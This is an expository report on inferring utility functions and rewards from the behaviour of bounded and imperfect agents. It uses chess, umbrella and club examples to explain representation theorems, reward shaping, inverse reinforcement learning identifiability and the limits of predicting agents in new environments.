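# Attributing preferences to bounded and imperfect agents

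## What it means to say that an agent has a utility function

Attributing preferences to an agent means working out what the agent wants from what it does. Economists do this with shoppers, philosophers of mind with people and animals, and machine-learning researchers with people whose aims they want a program to learn. They usually write the result as a utility function, which gives higher scores to the outcomes, or whole histories of events, that the agent prefers. The task would be fairly easy if agents always did what best served their wants, but mostly they don't. They run out of time, slip, misjudge and believe false things, so an observer who sees only the behaviour has to decide how much of it to attribute to the agent's wants and how much to its failings.

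A chess player who loses a game may have wanted to win and played badly, or she may have wanted to lose, so that a nephew could have his first victory, and played well. The same list of moves is consistent with both explanations.

### From utility to behaviour, and back

The player's environment is everything that responds to her moves: the board, the rules and her opponent. Her policy is the rule that gives her move, or her probabilities over moves, in every possible position. Most positions never arise, so one game shows only a small part of her policy. Her beliefs are the probabilities she assigns to things she cannot observe, such as whether her opponent will spot a threat.

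The philosopher Johanna Thoma sets out decisions as a matrix, a format that has been standard since Leonard Savage's work of 1954. Each row is an action, each column a possible state of the world, and each cell the outcome when that action meets that state. Her example is whether to live on a boat that may not be seaworthy. For the chess player, suppose she can leave her queen open to capture as bait for a trap, and suppose these are her chances of winning:

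| | Opponent sees the trap | Opponent misses it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Offer the queen | 10% | 90% |
| Play safe | 50% | 50% |

Let p be the probability she gives to her opponent seeing the trap. Offering the queen then wins with probability 0.1p + 0.9(1 − p), which is 0.9 − 0.8p. If a win has utility 1 and a loss 0 (ignoring draws for now), the offer beats safe play whenever p is below 0.5. If those utilities are swapped, it beats safe play whenever p is above 0.5. So the offer is the best move both for a player who wants to win and puts p at 0.2 and for a player who wants to lose and puts p at 0.8. In both cases its expected utility is 0.74, against 0.5 for safe play.

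We rationalise a behaviour by giving a utility function, and beliefs if needed, that make the behaviour optimal. Two opposite utility functions rationalise the queen offer, each paired with different beliefs. But the player may also be blundering. If she wants to win and thinks her opponent will probably see the trap, the offer is not optimal given her own goal and beliefs.

A policy is optimal when no other policy has higher expected utility, but this definition doesn't specify whose probabilities to use. If a player sets a trap because she expects her opponent to miss it, when opponents actually see such traps four times in five, her choice is optimal given her beliefs but bad given the true probabilities.

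In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trial and error, researchers usually build the utility function from a reward function, which scores single steps. The utility of a whole history is the discounted sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. If the player gets a reward of 1 for checkmate and 0 otherwise, with γ = 0.99, a win at step 20 has a utility of about 0.82 and a win at step 60 about 0.55, so she prefers quicker wins. If she instead gets a reward for each piece she captures, her utility function ranks some lost games above some won ones.

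An observer could easily confuse those two players, since people who want to win also like taking pieces. The forum post *Distinctions when discussing utility functions* calls a utility function terminal if it describes an agent's ultimate values, and proximal if it describes the agent's preferences over particular states of the world or actions, such as most players' attachment to the queen.

The forward problem starts from a utility function, beliefs and an environment and asks for the optimal policy. In chess nobody can compute the answer, but there is one (or several, where moves tie). The inverse problem starts from behaviour and asks for the utility function, and the queen offer has already shown that one piece of behaviour may have several answers. Departures from the optimal policy make the inverse problem harder, and they come in kinds that an observer would want to keep apart:

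- Computational limits. She looks three moves ahead and the refutation comes on the fifth. More thinking time would help.
- Noise. Her attention lapses and she touches the wrong piece. Put her in the same position ten times and the error mostly washes out.
- Systematic bias. She overrates her knights in every game. Repetition does not wash this out, and a longer clock may not help either.
- False belief. She misremembers how her opponent answers a certain opening. Her reasoning may be flawless, and the cure is information.

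A bounded agent has limited computation, memory or information. An imperfect agent is one whose policy falls short of the best one for its goals, for any reason. These categories overlap in practice. For example, a chess player short of time may fall back on a rule such as "give check whenever you can", so her limited computation produces a bias. Bias is especially hard to distinguish from preference because it is consistent. A player who overrates knights can make the same moves, even over a lifetime, as one who is simply fond of them.

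### What the representation theorems give

In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked out when an agent's preferences alone are enough to determine a utility function. Their theorem concerns prospects, which are lotteries that yield various outcomes with known probabilities. It assumes that the agent can rank any two prospects and that her ranking is transitive, so if she prefers P to Q and Q to R, she prefers P to R. It also assumes continuity, which means roughly that a small enough chance of any outcome, however good or bad, can be outweighed. The last assumption is independence, which means that if she likes P at least as much as Q, she still does when the same third prospect is mixed into both in the same proportion.

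If her preferences meet these conditions, there is a function u on outcomes such that she weakly prefers prospect P to prospect Q exactly when V(P) is at least V(Q) (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Bounded Rationality*). Here V(P) = Σ pᵢu(xᵢ) is the average utility of P's outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

The numbers come from her choices. Suppose we set the utility of a win at 1 and of a loss at 0, then offer her a choice between a draw and a gamble that wins with probability q and loses otherwise. If she is indifferent when q is 0.6, a draw has utility 0.6 for her, even though tournaments award half a point for it. The choice of 1 and 0 was arbitrary. If we multiply every utility by 20 and subtract 10, a win has utility 10, a draw 2 and a loss −10, and every preference between gambles stays the same. So u is unique up to scale and zero point, much as temperature is in Celsius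 or Fahrenheit.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern took the probabilities as given. Savage used a longer list of axioms to derive both the agent's probabilities and her utilities from her preferences among acts whose results depend on the unknown state of the world. According to the encyclopedia entry *Decision Theory*, the probability function is unique, and the utility function is unique once one picks a unit and a zero.

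This is consistent with the queen offer, where two pairs of beliefs and desires fitted one move. Savage's theorem uses the agent's preferences over every possible act, including side bets, and someone watching a chess game doesn't have that data. One such bet would let the player choose between a prize if her opponent sees the trap and the same prize if he misses it. If the prize is worth the same to her in both cases, the hopeful player (p = 0.2) bets that he will miss it, and the player who wants to lose (p = 0.8) bets that he will see it.

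The theorems establish that a consistent agent chooses as if she were maximising expected utility. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory*, Lyle Zynda and Meacham and Weisberg (2011, *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*), among others, object that the probabilities and utilities derived from her preferences need not be her actual beliefs and desires. Some other formula might fit her preferences equally well and her psychology better. The notes reply that inference to the best explanation still seems to favour taking the derived functions as her real beliefs and desires. This reply has some force for an agent who satisfies the axioms, since her consistency would otherwise be a coincidence. It has much less force for an agent who breaks them, because she doesn't have the consistency that needs explaining.

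Suppose our player's preferences form a cycle. When choosing what to prepare as Black, she picks the Sicilian Defence over the French, the French over the Caro-Kann, and the Caro-Kann over the Sicilian. A utility function would need u(Sicilian) > u(French) > u(Caro-Kann) > u(Sicilian), which no numbers can satisfy. She therefore has no utility scale or zero point, and none of the three openings is her best option. She is also vulnerable to what decision theorists call a money pump. Starting from the Sicilian, she pays a small fee to swap it for the Caro-Kann, another to swap that for the French, and a third to get back to the Sicilian.

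Even if one of the three choices was a slip and the other two show what she really wants, we can't tell from the choices alone which one was the slip. Reversing her choice between the Caro-Kann and the Sicilian makes the Sicilian her favourite. Reversing the choice between the Sicilian and the French makes the French her favourite, and reversing the choice between the French and the Caro-Kann makes the Caro-Kann her favourite. Each correction changes only one choice, so we have no reason to prefer one correction over the others.

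An agent can be immune to money pumps without having a utility function. A speaker in *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets* points out that inferring a utility function from this immunity requires also assuming that the system does not pass up certain gains. For example, an agent that refuses every swap loses nothing to a money pump, but it also turns down swaps that would make it better off.

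### Reading preferences off choices

The theorems start from preferences, so applying them requires a way to determine what an agent prefers. The standard approach in economics is revealed preference, which dates to Paul Samuelson in 1938. If a person chose A when B was available, she has revealed that she prefers A to B. The approach is appealing because choices, unlike desires, can be observed. But applied strictly, the rule leaves no room for mistakes, so it implies that a chess player who accidentally leaves her queen hanging preferred to do so.

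The philosopher Daniel Dennett based the attribution of beliefs and desires on prediction. To take the intentional stance towards a system is to treat it as having beliefs and desires, assume that it acts rationally on them, and predict its behaviour accordingly. Dennett's stock example is a chess computer. Its opponent does far better to ask what a player who wants to win would do than to trace the circuits. The stance can apply to a system with no inner store of desires, as long as the predictions are accurate. Because it assumes rationality, it helps least when the machine plays a bad move.

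Both approaches attach a utility function to one particular agent, and this report calls preferences agent-relative in that sense. (In ethics, an agent-relative reason is instead one that refers back to the person who has it, like a parent's reason to care for her own child.) Conversely, an agent's ability is relative to a utility function. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter note in *A Universal Measure of Intelligence for Artificial Agents* that experts' definitions typically tie intelligence to the ability to succeed in environments, and that success implies an objective. The player who lost is weak if the objective was to win, but she may be very good if it was to lose.

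Legg and Hutter's measure uses an objective supplied from outside the agent. *Intelligence Metrics and Decision Theories* describes a set-up in which an agent sends a sequence of actions to an environment and receives observations, which include a special channel that carries utility. The scorer uses this channel to determine how well the agent did. People and animals have no such channel, so their objective is unknown.

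### Whether an imperfect agent has a utility function at all

In March 2014 Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, posted a puzzle on an online forum about making vague concepts precise. One commenter, apparently Vanessa Kosoy, who wrote there as Squark, replied that the concept to make precise for a safe AI was "agent with given utility function". One could then point the AI at a human and have it maximise that human's utility function. Armstrong answered that humans follow nothing like a utility function, so the AI would be constructing one where none exists.

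Armstrong's evidence was that human preferences violate the usual axioms: they are intransitive, shift with the framing of a question and change over time. He also noted that people on holiday will pay to hear early whether they got a job, although they can do nothing with the news until they are home. Armstrong said that he himself often preferred A to B, B to C and C to A, and he saw no reason to insist that his real preferences were transitive and that he failed to act on them. He knew of nothing in the brain that looked like a pristine utility function with a poor mechanism for carrying it out.

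Kosoy replied with the example of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue often played moves that were not ideal, yet it still seems fair to say that it was optimising for a win. On this view, an intransitive choice is evidence that the agent chose suboptimally, not evidence about its ultimate values. The job news is not a counterexample either, because uncertainty makes people nervous, which is unpleasant, and they pay to stop it.

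Armstrong then described people in more detail, as having various mental modules that have their own preferences and often cut deliberation short, and a slower, more rational system that occasionally intervenes to prevent a money pump. Kosoy replied by comparing this to a chess program that sometimes uses quick heuristics and sometimes searches ten moves deep. Not all of the program's decisions are rational, but its utility function is still to win the game.

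The Deep Blue argument shows that an agent can have a goal and still pursue it imperfectly, so a list of human inconsistencies cannot by itself prove that humans have no utility function. But we know Deep Blue's goal because its engineers built it to win and said so. Someone who saw only its moves, without the rulebook or the engineers' account, would need a separate argument to show that it was trying to win. Humans have no engineers who can tell us their goal, so the analogy assumes knowledge we lack in the human case.

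Armstrong had earlier suggested that when someone's revealed preferences form a cycle, an AI should ask the person how to resolve it. Kosoy also found a weakness in this position, asking what the person would be reporting if she had no underlying transitive preferences. One possible reply is that she would be making a decision rather than reporting anything, though a utility function she adopts when asked differs from one she had all along.

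By this stage Kosoy was arguing more about definition than about brains, and claimed that one can define a utility function for any agent, with a stable result for intelligent agents and probably an unstable one for the rest. The proposal was, roughly, to pick the utility function by which the agent counts as most intelligent. A later section covers the formula. Armstrong thought such a definition was trivial to satisfy. No two choices are identical, so one can describe each in enough detail to make it unique, then write a utility function that favours whatever the agent did. His example was a person with a strong preference for leading with the left foot on seeing a deodorant advertisement on certain Tuesday mornings. Kosoy replied that the function scores possible universes, not choices, which blocks the trick, but conceded that simpler utility functions might need extra weight.

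The reply probably does not block it. A universe includes the agent's choices, so a function that scores universes can score them by what the agent does in them. Armstrong's trick also doesn't depend on the agent being irrational. According to *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, a later forum post, the same kind of construction works for any policy, including that of an agent who never makes a mistake.

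## Why many utility functions fit even a perfectly rational agent

Even if an agent has unlimited time to think and always takes the best available action for what she wants, and an observer can see her whole policy, many utility functions fit that policy. Common sense is enough to rule out some of these, but the rest are sensible, and choosing between them takes extra data or assumptions.

### A utility function made to order

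Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, gave the general recipe in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*. Take any policy, however odd. Give a complete history a utility of 1 if every action in it is the one the policy prescribes, and 0 otherwise. An agent who follows the policy gets 1 for certain and no agent can get more, so the policy is optimal. (If the policy randomises, give 1 to every history that contains only actions the policy might take.)

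The score has to depend on the whole history, because giving a point for each move that follows the policy can reward disobedience. If the policy is to resign on move 10, a player who obeys gets 10 points, but she gets 39 if she plays on to move 40 and follows the policy on all the other moves.

If utility can depend on the whole history, any series of choices is consistent with maximizing some utility function. This includes the choices of the chess player with circular preferences among openings, who paid three fees to end up where she began. A utility function over histories can give its top score to holding the Caro-Kann after the first swap, the French after the second and the Sicilian after the third. Under that function, nobody exploited her, because she got the sequence she wanted at a price she was happy to pay.

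A utility function that nobody can write down without already knowing the agent's policy is useless for prediction. Consider a robot whose motors are controlled by a random number generator. For any sequence of twitches it produces, some utility function scores that sequence highest. But the robot does nothing about a failing battery, whereas a robot that wanted to twitch, in the ordinary sense of wanting, would try to keep itself powered.

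Shah was objecting to the argument that coherent agents maximise expected utility, so a capable AI will pursue goals and therefore be dangerous. Katja Grace's *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, published by AI Impacts, restates his objection that if "goal-directed" covers all behaviour, being goal-directed can't imply danger, since not all behaviour is dangerous. Grace separates this empty sense from the everyday one, in which a goal-directed creature behaves in similar ways across situations and gathers resources.

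### Scoring only states of the world

The made-to-order utility function seems illegitimate because it scores the agent's actions and ignores their results. A natural fix is to allow only utility functions over states of the world at a single moment. This is an extra assumption, because von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem applies to any set of outcomes, whether they are momentary states or histories.

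Restricting utility functions to snapshots rather than histories can rule out some behavior. If the only snapshots are "has the Sicilian", "has the French" and "has the Caro-Kann", no function fits the player's cycle. But a fuller description of the snapshot after her third swap is "has the Sicilian and is three fees poorer", and a function that scores this above "has the Sicilian" makes her coherent. A snapshot of the whole world also includes the clock on the wall, the player's memories and her scoresheet, which lists every move of the game. A function of such detailed snapshots can fit nearly any behavior that a function of histories can.

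So the restriction rules out utility functions only if the states are coarse, and then someone has to choose which features count. People tend to choose the features they care about themselves, so the observer's own values affect the measurement. Coarse states also leave out some real preferences. For example, a player who wants to win without secret help from a computer cares how the final position came about, but the position on the board is the same with or without that help.

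A better defence of the restriction appeals to where agents come from. Evolution favours animals that end up fed and alive, and engineers usually grade a learning program on its results. Agents that spend their energy running in circles do badly under either process, so we should expect most agents to have preferences about results. This is a good reason to set the made-to-order function aside for animals and for many trained programs. But it relies on a premise about the agent's history, which the observer can't get from the behaviour alone. Even with the restriction, a great many utility functions over results still fit the behaviour. Another defence, which a later section takes up, is to penalise complicated utility functions.

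### Different rewards, same behaviour

The simplest reward function that fits a perfectly rational agent's behaviour gives 0 everywhere. It makes every policy optimal, because every policy earns the same total reward. An observer can rule it out by assumption, but no behaviour of a perfectly rational agent contradicts it.

Rewards, like utilities, also have no fixed scale or zero point. Adding a constant c to every step adds c/(1 − γ) to the utility of every endless history, which changes nothing. (In a game that can end, the constant does matter. A bonus for each move gives the player a reason to drag the game out.)

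The less obvious case is potential shaping, which Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, traces to work by Ng and colleagues in 1999. Choose any function Φ that assigns a number, the potential, to each state. Then replace the reward r for taking action a in state s with

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + γE[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s),

where s′ is the next state and E is the average over what that state might be. The agent collects the potential of the state she enters, discounted by one step, and pays the potential of the state she leaves.

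A chess player is either at home or at the club each evening, and she can stay where she is or move to the other place. Staying at home gives her a reward of 1, staying at the club gives 2, and moving gives 0. The discount factor γ is 0.9, and we choose the potentials Φ(home) = 10 and Φ(club) = 0. The value of an action in the table is its reward plus the discounted value of acting optimally from then on.

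| State and action | r | r′ | Value under r | Value under r′ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Home, stay in | 1 | 0 | 17.2 | 7.2 |
| Home, go to the club | 0 | −10 | 18 | 8 |
| Club, stay | 2 | 2 | 20 | 20 |
| Club, go home | 0 | 9 | 16.2 | 16.2 |

The best policy under both r and r′ is to go to the club and stay there, even though someone who read only the r′ column would think she dreads going to the club and loves coming home. The shaping lowers the value of both actions by 10 at home and changes neither at the club, so the gap between the two actions is still 0.8 at home and 3.8 at the club.

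This is no accident of the numbers. Along any history s₀, s₁, s₂, … the shaping terms add up to

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) + …

Each potential after the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so everything cancels except −Φ(s₀), provided Φ is bounded so that the final term goes to zero. The total reward of every history that starts in the same state therefore shifts by the same amount, which leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. Adding a constant to all rewards is the special case in which Φ is the same in every state.

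The ambiguity is often harmless. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a project that inferred travellers' route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips, using a model with 360 million parameters. Its recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24 per cent. Without discounting, a potential adds the same amount to every route between the same two points, so a route planner can rank routes correctly without knowing which shaped reward is the true one.

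Two reward functions that no observer could tell apart in one environment can predict opposite behaviour when the environment changes. Suppose someone locks the club door from outside, so that a player who chooses "go home" remains in the club. With reward r she stays and plays, since trying the door earns her nothing. With reward r′ she tries the door every evening forever, because each attempt earns a reward of 9 and playing earns 2. The 9 includes a discounted reward for arriving at home, which she still receives even though she no longer arrives there.

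Economists care about this because they often want to study changes of environment. Denmark taxes new cars very heavily and has seldom varied the rate, as Rawat and Rust recount, so past data can't show directly what a lower tax would do. Gillingham and colleagues (2022) therefore estimated drivers' preferences under the existing tax and computed what the same drivers would do under different taxes. They concluded that a lower tax on new cars combined with a higher tax on petrol would leave most Danes better off, raise revenue and cut carbon emissions. Such a forecast requires the right reward function, or at least one whose errors don't matter for the tax change being studied.

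### What a little noise gives away

A perfectly rational agent's choices reveal which action is best, but not how much better it is than the alternatives. In the club example, the player would behave the same way if the reward for staying at the club were 200 instead of 2. An observer learns more from an agent whose choices are somewhat random, provided the observer knows the form of the randomness.

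The usual model is Boltzmann rationality, in which the probability of an action rises exponentially with its value:

π(a | s) = exp Q(s, a) / Σ exp Q(s, b),

where the sum runs over all available actions b. Here π is the policy and Q(s, a) is the value of the action, which is r(s, a) + γE[V(s′)]. V(s) is the value of being in the state, and in this model it equals log Σ exp Q(s, b). If the player goes to the club nine times as often as she stays in, going must be worth log 9, or about 2.2 units, more to her. An agent with constant rewards would choose at random, so the observer can now recognise indifference.

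Researchers explain the randomness in an agent's choices in two ways. In dynamic discrete choice, a branch of econometrics, the agent always picks the best action, but her payoffs include shocks that she sees and the analyst doesn't, so she looks erratic to the analyst even though she is perfectly rational. In maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, the agent gets a bonus for varying her choices. Kang proves that the two models give the same policy and the same distribution of data when their scales match, so no record of states and actions can be used to tell them apart.

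The formula for π can be solved for the reward. Taking logarithms gives log π(a | s) = Q(s, a) − V(s), and so

r(s, a) = log π(a | s) + V(s) − γE[V(s′)].

The observer knows π but not V. Any bounded function can take V's place, because a reward built this way always leads back to the same π. The general result is a theorem of Magnac and Thesmar (2002), which Cao and colleagues (2021) stated for inverse reinforcement learning. In Kang's version, if the transition probabilities and discount factor are fixed, two bounded reward functions produce the same noisily optimal policy if and only if they differ by a potential-based shaping term. More data from the same environment can't shrink the set of rewards that fit π.

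The set includes log π(a | s), the reward when V is 0 everywhere, which is higher for actions the agent was more likely to take anyway. It is the noisy counterpart of Shah's made-to-order function, but it is useful, as van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026) showed in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*. Shaping changes the value of every policy by the same amount, so an analyst can treat log π as the reward and still compute correctly how much better one policy is than another for the agent, as long as the environment stays the same.

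The units of the inferred rewards are arbitrary, because doubling both an agent's rewards and the noise in its choices leaves its behavior unchanged. Van der Laan and colleagues therefore fix the noise at 1 and measure rewards relative to it. If we don't know how noisy someone's choices are, we can't tell how strong her preferences are.

### Fixing the potential by assumption

Economists usually settle the rest by declaring the reward of one action known in every state. They call it the anchor action. In a classic study of bus maintenance, the anchor is "replace the engine", and the analyst takes its cost as given. With the anchor's reward set to 0, the equation above becomes

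V(s) = γE[V(s′)] − log π(anchor | s),

where the average is over the states that follow the anchor action. This has exactly one bounded solution. With V in hand, the analyst can compute the reward of every other action.

Kang calls the anchor a normalisation because it doesn't limit which preferences the model can represent. That is right within one environment, but the choice of anchor affects what the model predicts in other environments. In the club example, the rule "moving is neutral" gives back the original reward r. The rule "staying put is neutral" seems equally harmless, but it corresponds to potentials of 10 for home and 20 for the club, and makes going to the club worth 8 and going home −11. Suppose the club shuts and anyone who sets out for it ends up back at home. The player stays in under the first rule, but under the second she sets out every evening and collects 8 each time.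 An anchor is safe when the analyst knows what the action is worth, as with the price of an engine.

Another way to determine the potential is to assume, as in the earlier restriction to states of the world, that the reward depends on the state alone. By the same theorem, a noisily optimal agent's state-only reward is identifiable up to an added constant if and only if every non-constant potential has a shaping term that differs between actions in at least one state. The club example meets this condition because staying and moving lead to different places, so a potential that differed between the two places would produce a preference between actions. If both actions always led to the same place, the agent's choices would not reveal which state she liked.

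Machine-learning researchers have tried to learn the split between reward and potential from data. Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, which Fu and colleagues introduced in 2017, trains a classifier to distinguish the expert's steps from an imitator's while the imitator learns to fool it. The classifier's score has two parts, one meant to be the reward and the other a potential. Kang shows that if training reaches its ideal end point, the total score equals log π, which an analyst could estimate directly by counting choices. Extracting a reward from this score requires a state-only reward, deterministic transitions, sufficient coverage and connection among the states, and training that reaches the ideal end point. If any of these conditions fails, the shaping ambiguity returns.

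### A second environment or a second discount factor

The locked door suggests a way to learn more without assuming more about the reward, which is to watch the same agent somewhere else. Suppose she has the same reward function in two environments, with transition averages E₁ and E₂ and discount factors γ₁ and γ₂, and that she is noisily optimal in both. Any reward that fits her behaviour in both must differ from the true one by a shaping term of each kind at once. So the ambiguity that remains consists of pairs of potentials for which

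Φ₁(s) − γ₁E₁[Φ₁(s′)] = Φ₂(s) − γ₂E₂[Φ₂(s′)]

for every state and action. The reward is identifiable up to an added constant exactly when the only such pairs are constant functions.

In the club example, let the second environment be the one with the locked door, with γ at 0.9 in both. Staying at home has the same effect in both environments, so the equation requires Φ₁(home) = Φ₂(home). Going to the club also has the same effect in both, so Φ₁(club) = Φ₂(club). The remaining action, "go home", leads home in one environment and back to the club in the other. The equation holds for this action only if home and club have equal potentials, so the potential is constant and the ambiguity is gone.

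A second discount factor works as well. If the door stays unlocked in both data sets, but γ is 0.9 in one and 0.5 in the other, the two "stay" equations make Φ₂ equal to 0.2Φ₁ in both places. Substituting this into the equation for going to the club gives 0.8Φ₁(home) = 0.8Φ₁(club), so the potential is again constant. An observer doesn't need to find a less patient player to get such data. If the club might close for good after any evening, with a known probability and nothing to gain or lose afterwards, the same player should discount the future more heavily.

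Observing an agent in more environments or with more discount factors does not help if its actions have no influence on which state comes next. For example, a person's choice of clothes each morning can show which clothes she prefers in each kind of weather, but not which weather she prefers, because her choice does not affect the weather.

The method also assumes things the observer may not know. The reward function and the scale of the noise must be the same in both environments, though a person may well enjoy an evening less when the door is locked. Van der Laan and colleagues take the discount factor as known, because inferring it from choices requires further assumptions or other information. And for a perfectly rational agent with no noise, a second environment yields only inequalities. If she doesn't try the locked door, staying is worth at least as much to her as trying it, which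 rules out r′ but leaves infinitely many other reward functions.

### When the observer doesn't know the beliefs

So far the observer has known what the agent expects each action to lead to. Without that knowledge, even a choice about whether to take an umbrella is ambiguous. Ana and Ben both take one. Each values having it if it rains and finds it a nuisance if it stays dry.

| | Chance of rain, in their view | Gain if it rains | Nuisance if dry |
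| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ana | 20% | 8 | 1 |
| Ben | 80% | 2 | 4 |

Ana thinks there is a 20% chance of rain, but she hates getting wet. Ben thinks there is an 80% chance and hardly minds getting wet, but he hates carrying an umbrella in the sun. If Ana takes an umbrella, her expected gain from staying dry is 0.2 × 8 = 1.6, and her expected nuisance from carrying it in the sun is 0.8 × 1 = 0.8. For Ben, these are 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 and 0.2 × 4 = 0.8. Taking the umbrella therefore gives each of them a net expected gain of 0.8.

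The match extends to every other choice that depends on the weather. If we multiply a state's probability by four and divide all utilities in that state by four, their product stays the same, and so does every act's expected utility, so choices determine only the products. Economists call such utilities state-dependent because the same thing can be worth more in one state than in another.

The side bet in the previous section separated a chess player's beliefs from her desires, provided the prize was worth the same to her either way. When that condition fails, two people with different beliefs and desires can make the same choices. Suppose Ana and Ben can each choose between £10 if it rains and £10 if it stays dry. Ana bets on dry weather because she expects it. Ben expects rain but also bets on dry weather, because money is worth a quarter as much to him as to Ana when it rains and four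 times as much when it doesn't. Perhaps everything he would buy with it needs sunshine. Savage got a unique probability function by assuming that a prize is worth the same whatever the state of the world. Observing how Ana and Ben respond to a weather forecast doesn't separate their beliefs from their desires either. If they agree on how reliable the forecast is, it multiplies their probabilities for each state by the same factors, apart from the rescaling that makes each person's probabilities sum to one, so they go on making the same choices as each other.

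An observer who knew either Ben's probabilities or his utilities could work out the other. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) note in *Formalising the intentional stance 1* that inferring preferences from choices requires knowledge of the agent's beliefs, and that inferring beliefs from behaviour requires some knowledge of what the agent values. They therefore ask which combinations of goal and belief fit a system's behaviour, rather than trying to separate the two.

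### Every system has an interpretation

McGregor and colleagues consider a theorist who studies a system, such as a robot built by somebody else for an unknown purpose. At each step the system receives one of finitely many sensor values and produces one of finitely many actions, perhaps at random. The theorist knows the system's full policy but nothing about its internal workings. She then imagines an environment that receives the system's actions, returns sensor values, and on some steps sends out a success signal that the system can't see. They call an environment with such a signal a teleo-environment. It describes a world the system might take itself to be in and something it might be trying to achieve there.

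The system's policy is optimal for a teleo-environment if no other policy has a higher probability of succeeding at least once. A theorist can then consistently treat the system as having the corresponding belief and goal. The imagined environment need not resemble the real one, so a theorist can attribute almost any belief to a thermostat, as long as its behaviour would be optimal if that belief were true.

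Every system has at least one such interpretation. If success is certain or impossible whatever the system does, then all policies are equally good and any behaviour is optimal, as with a constant reward function. A stricter requirement is that the system's policy be the only optimal one, so that the goal and belief together specify the behaviour. McGregor and colleagues prove that some teleo-environment meets this requirement exactly when the policy is deterministic.

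One half of the proof uses a variant of the made-to-order function. For any deterministic policy, it constructs a world in which departing from that policy immediately makes success permanently impossible. The other half concerns policies that randomise. Such a policy is a mixture of deterministic ones, and its chance of success is the average of theirs. If the mixture is optimal, so is each deterministic policy in it, which means that the mixture is not the only optimal policy. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) give the formal treatment in *Formalising the intentional stance 2*. They also point out that if every deterministic system is the unique best pursuer of some goal, this property can't be used to tell agents from non-agents by their behaviour.

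The rule changes for a system with limited powers, because a random policy can then be uniquely optimal. Suppose a driver must leave the motorway at the second exit but can't remember whether he has already passed one. If he always turns off, he leaves at the first exit, and if he never does, he misses both. If he tosses a coin at each exit, he succeeds a quarter of the time, since he has to drive on once and then turn off. No other memoryless policy does as well. McGregor and colleagues make the same point with a version of this problem, known as the absent-minded driver.

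Their framework also shows how easily an observer could misread a belief. Suppose the system's first step leads to success and world X with probability 0.9, and to failure and world Y with probability 0.1. The system can't tell the two worlds apart. In X, a further success would require action A, while in Y, success requires action B. The system cares only about succeeding at least once, so its best policy is always to choose B, because if it is in X it has already succeeded and its choice doesn't matter. Someone who watched it choose B would naturally conclude that it believed it was in Y, even though the probability of Y is only 0.1. McGregor and colleagues prove that the system's attributed beliefs can always update in this way, by Bayes' rule but on the assumption that it has not yet succeeded.

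The framework doesn't rank interpretations. It lets us attribute to an agent either the belief that every deviation means ruin or the belief that there is an apple to the left. McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that they can't yet say which attribution is more natural, but they suspect that the answer lies in bounded rationality.

### Known utility, unknown behaviour

In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) tested whether knowing an agent's utility function is enough to predict what it will do in a new environment. Their observer can see the utility that the agent maximises and has unlimited data from its training environment. The agent chooses using an internal causal model of the world, and within the training environment that model is right about the effects of every decision. They call such an agent grounded.

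Their main example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments. Recovery depends on the treatment, on blood pressure and on other factors that nobody records. The hospital now wants to use the system on patients who also take a second drug, which fixes their blood pressure at one level. Bellot and colleagues write down two causal models that agree about everything in training and disagree about this. The recovery rates that follow from them are:

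| | Treatment 0 | Treatment 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training, either model | 40% | 60% |
| With the second drug, first model | 20% | 80% |
| With the second drug, second model | 80% | 40% |

In training, the agent picks treatment 1 whichever model it has, so the observer can't tell from any amount of training data which model that is. With the second drug, the agent picks treatment 1 if it has the first model and treatment 0 if it has the second. Before seeing any training data, the observer knows only that the advantage the agent sees in treatment 1 lies between −1 and 1. The data narrow this range to between −0.4 and 0.8, which isn't enough to exclude either treatment.

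Bellot and colleagues prove an exact condition for when an observer can exclude a decision after an intervention like this one. Loosely, the condition is easier to meet if the new circumstances were common in training. The bounds get tighter if the agent is also grounded in other environments, where someone has already intervened on some of the relevant variables. If the agent learns that something has changed but neither it nor the observer knows how, the observer cannot exclude any decision, whatever behaviour was seen in training.

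These results assume near-ideal conditions, and relaxing them widens the bounds. If the agent's probabilities may be off by up to 0.1 (in total variation, a standard measure of distance between distributions), the lower bound on treatment 1's advantage falls from −0.4 to −0.55. The observer may also be wrong about the utility, for example if the agent has its own notion of health that only overlaps with the recorded one. If the agent counts a patient as healthy at least 90 per cent of the time when the record does, the bound is −0.64. If the two notions might be unrelated, the bound is −1, and the observer has learned nothing about the new situation.

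Even in training, some of the agent's beliefs cannot be inferred from its behaviour, such as whether it thinks a patient would have fared differently as a member of another group, which is a common definition of unfair treatment. Bellot and colleagues prove that every pattern of behaviour is consistent with the agent believing that group membership makes no difference. Beliefs about harm are a little easier to infer. Given the recovery rates in training, the agent may think that treatment 1 harms nobody who would have recovered with treatment 0, or that it harms up to 40 per cent of all patients.

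### How economists separate beliefs from preferences

Work on dynamic discrete choice also has to account for beliefs, because it tries to recover the preferences of real people who plan ahead. The standard model that Rawat and Rust set out has a reward function, a discount factor and the probabilities with which each action leads to each next state. Those probabilities describe both how the world changes and what the agent expects when she plans. Van der Laan and colleagues estimate them from the transitions in the data and use the same estimates in the agent's own calculation of what each action is worth. The analyst can then separate her preferences from her beliefs by assuming that her beliefs match the estimated probabilities.

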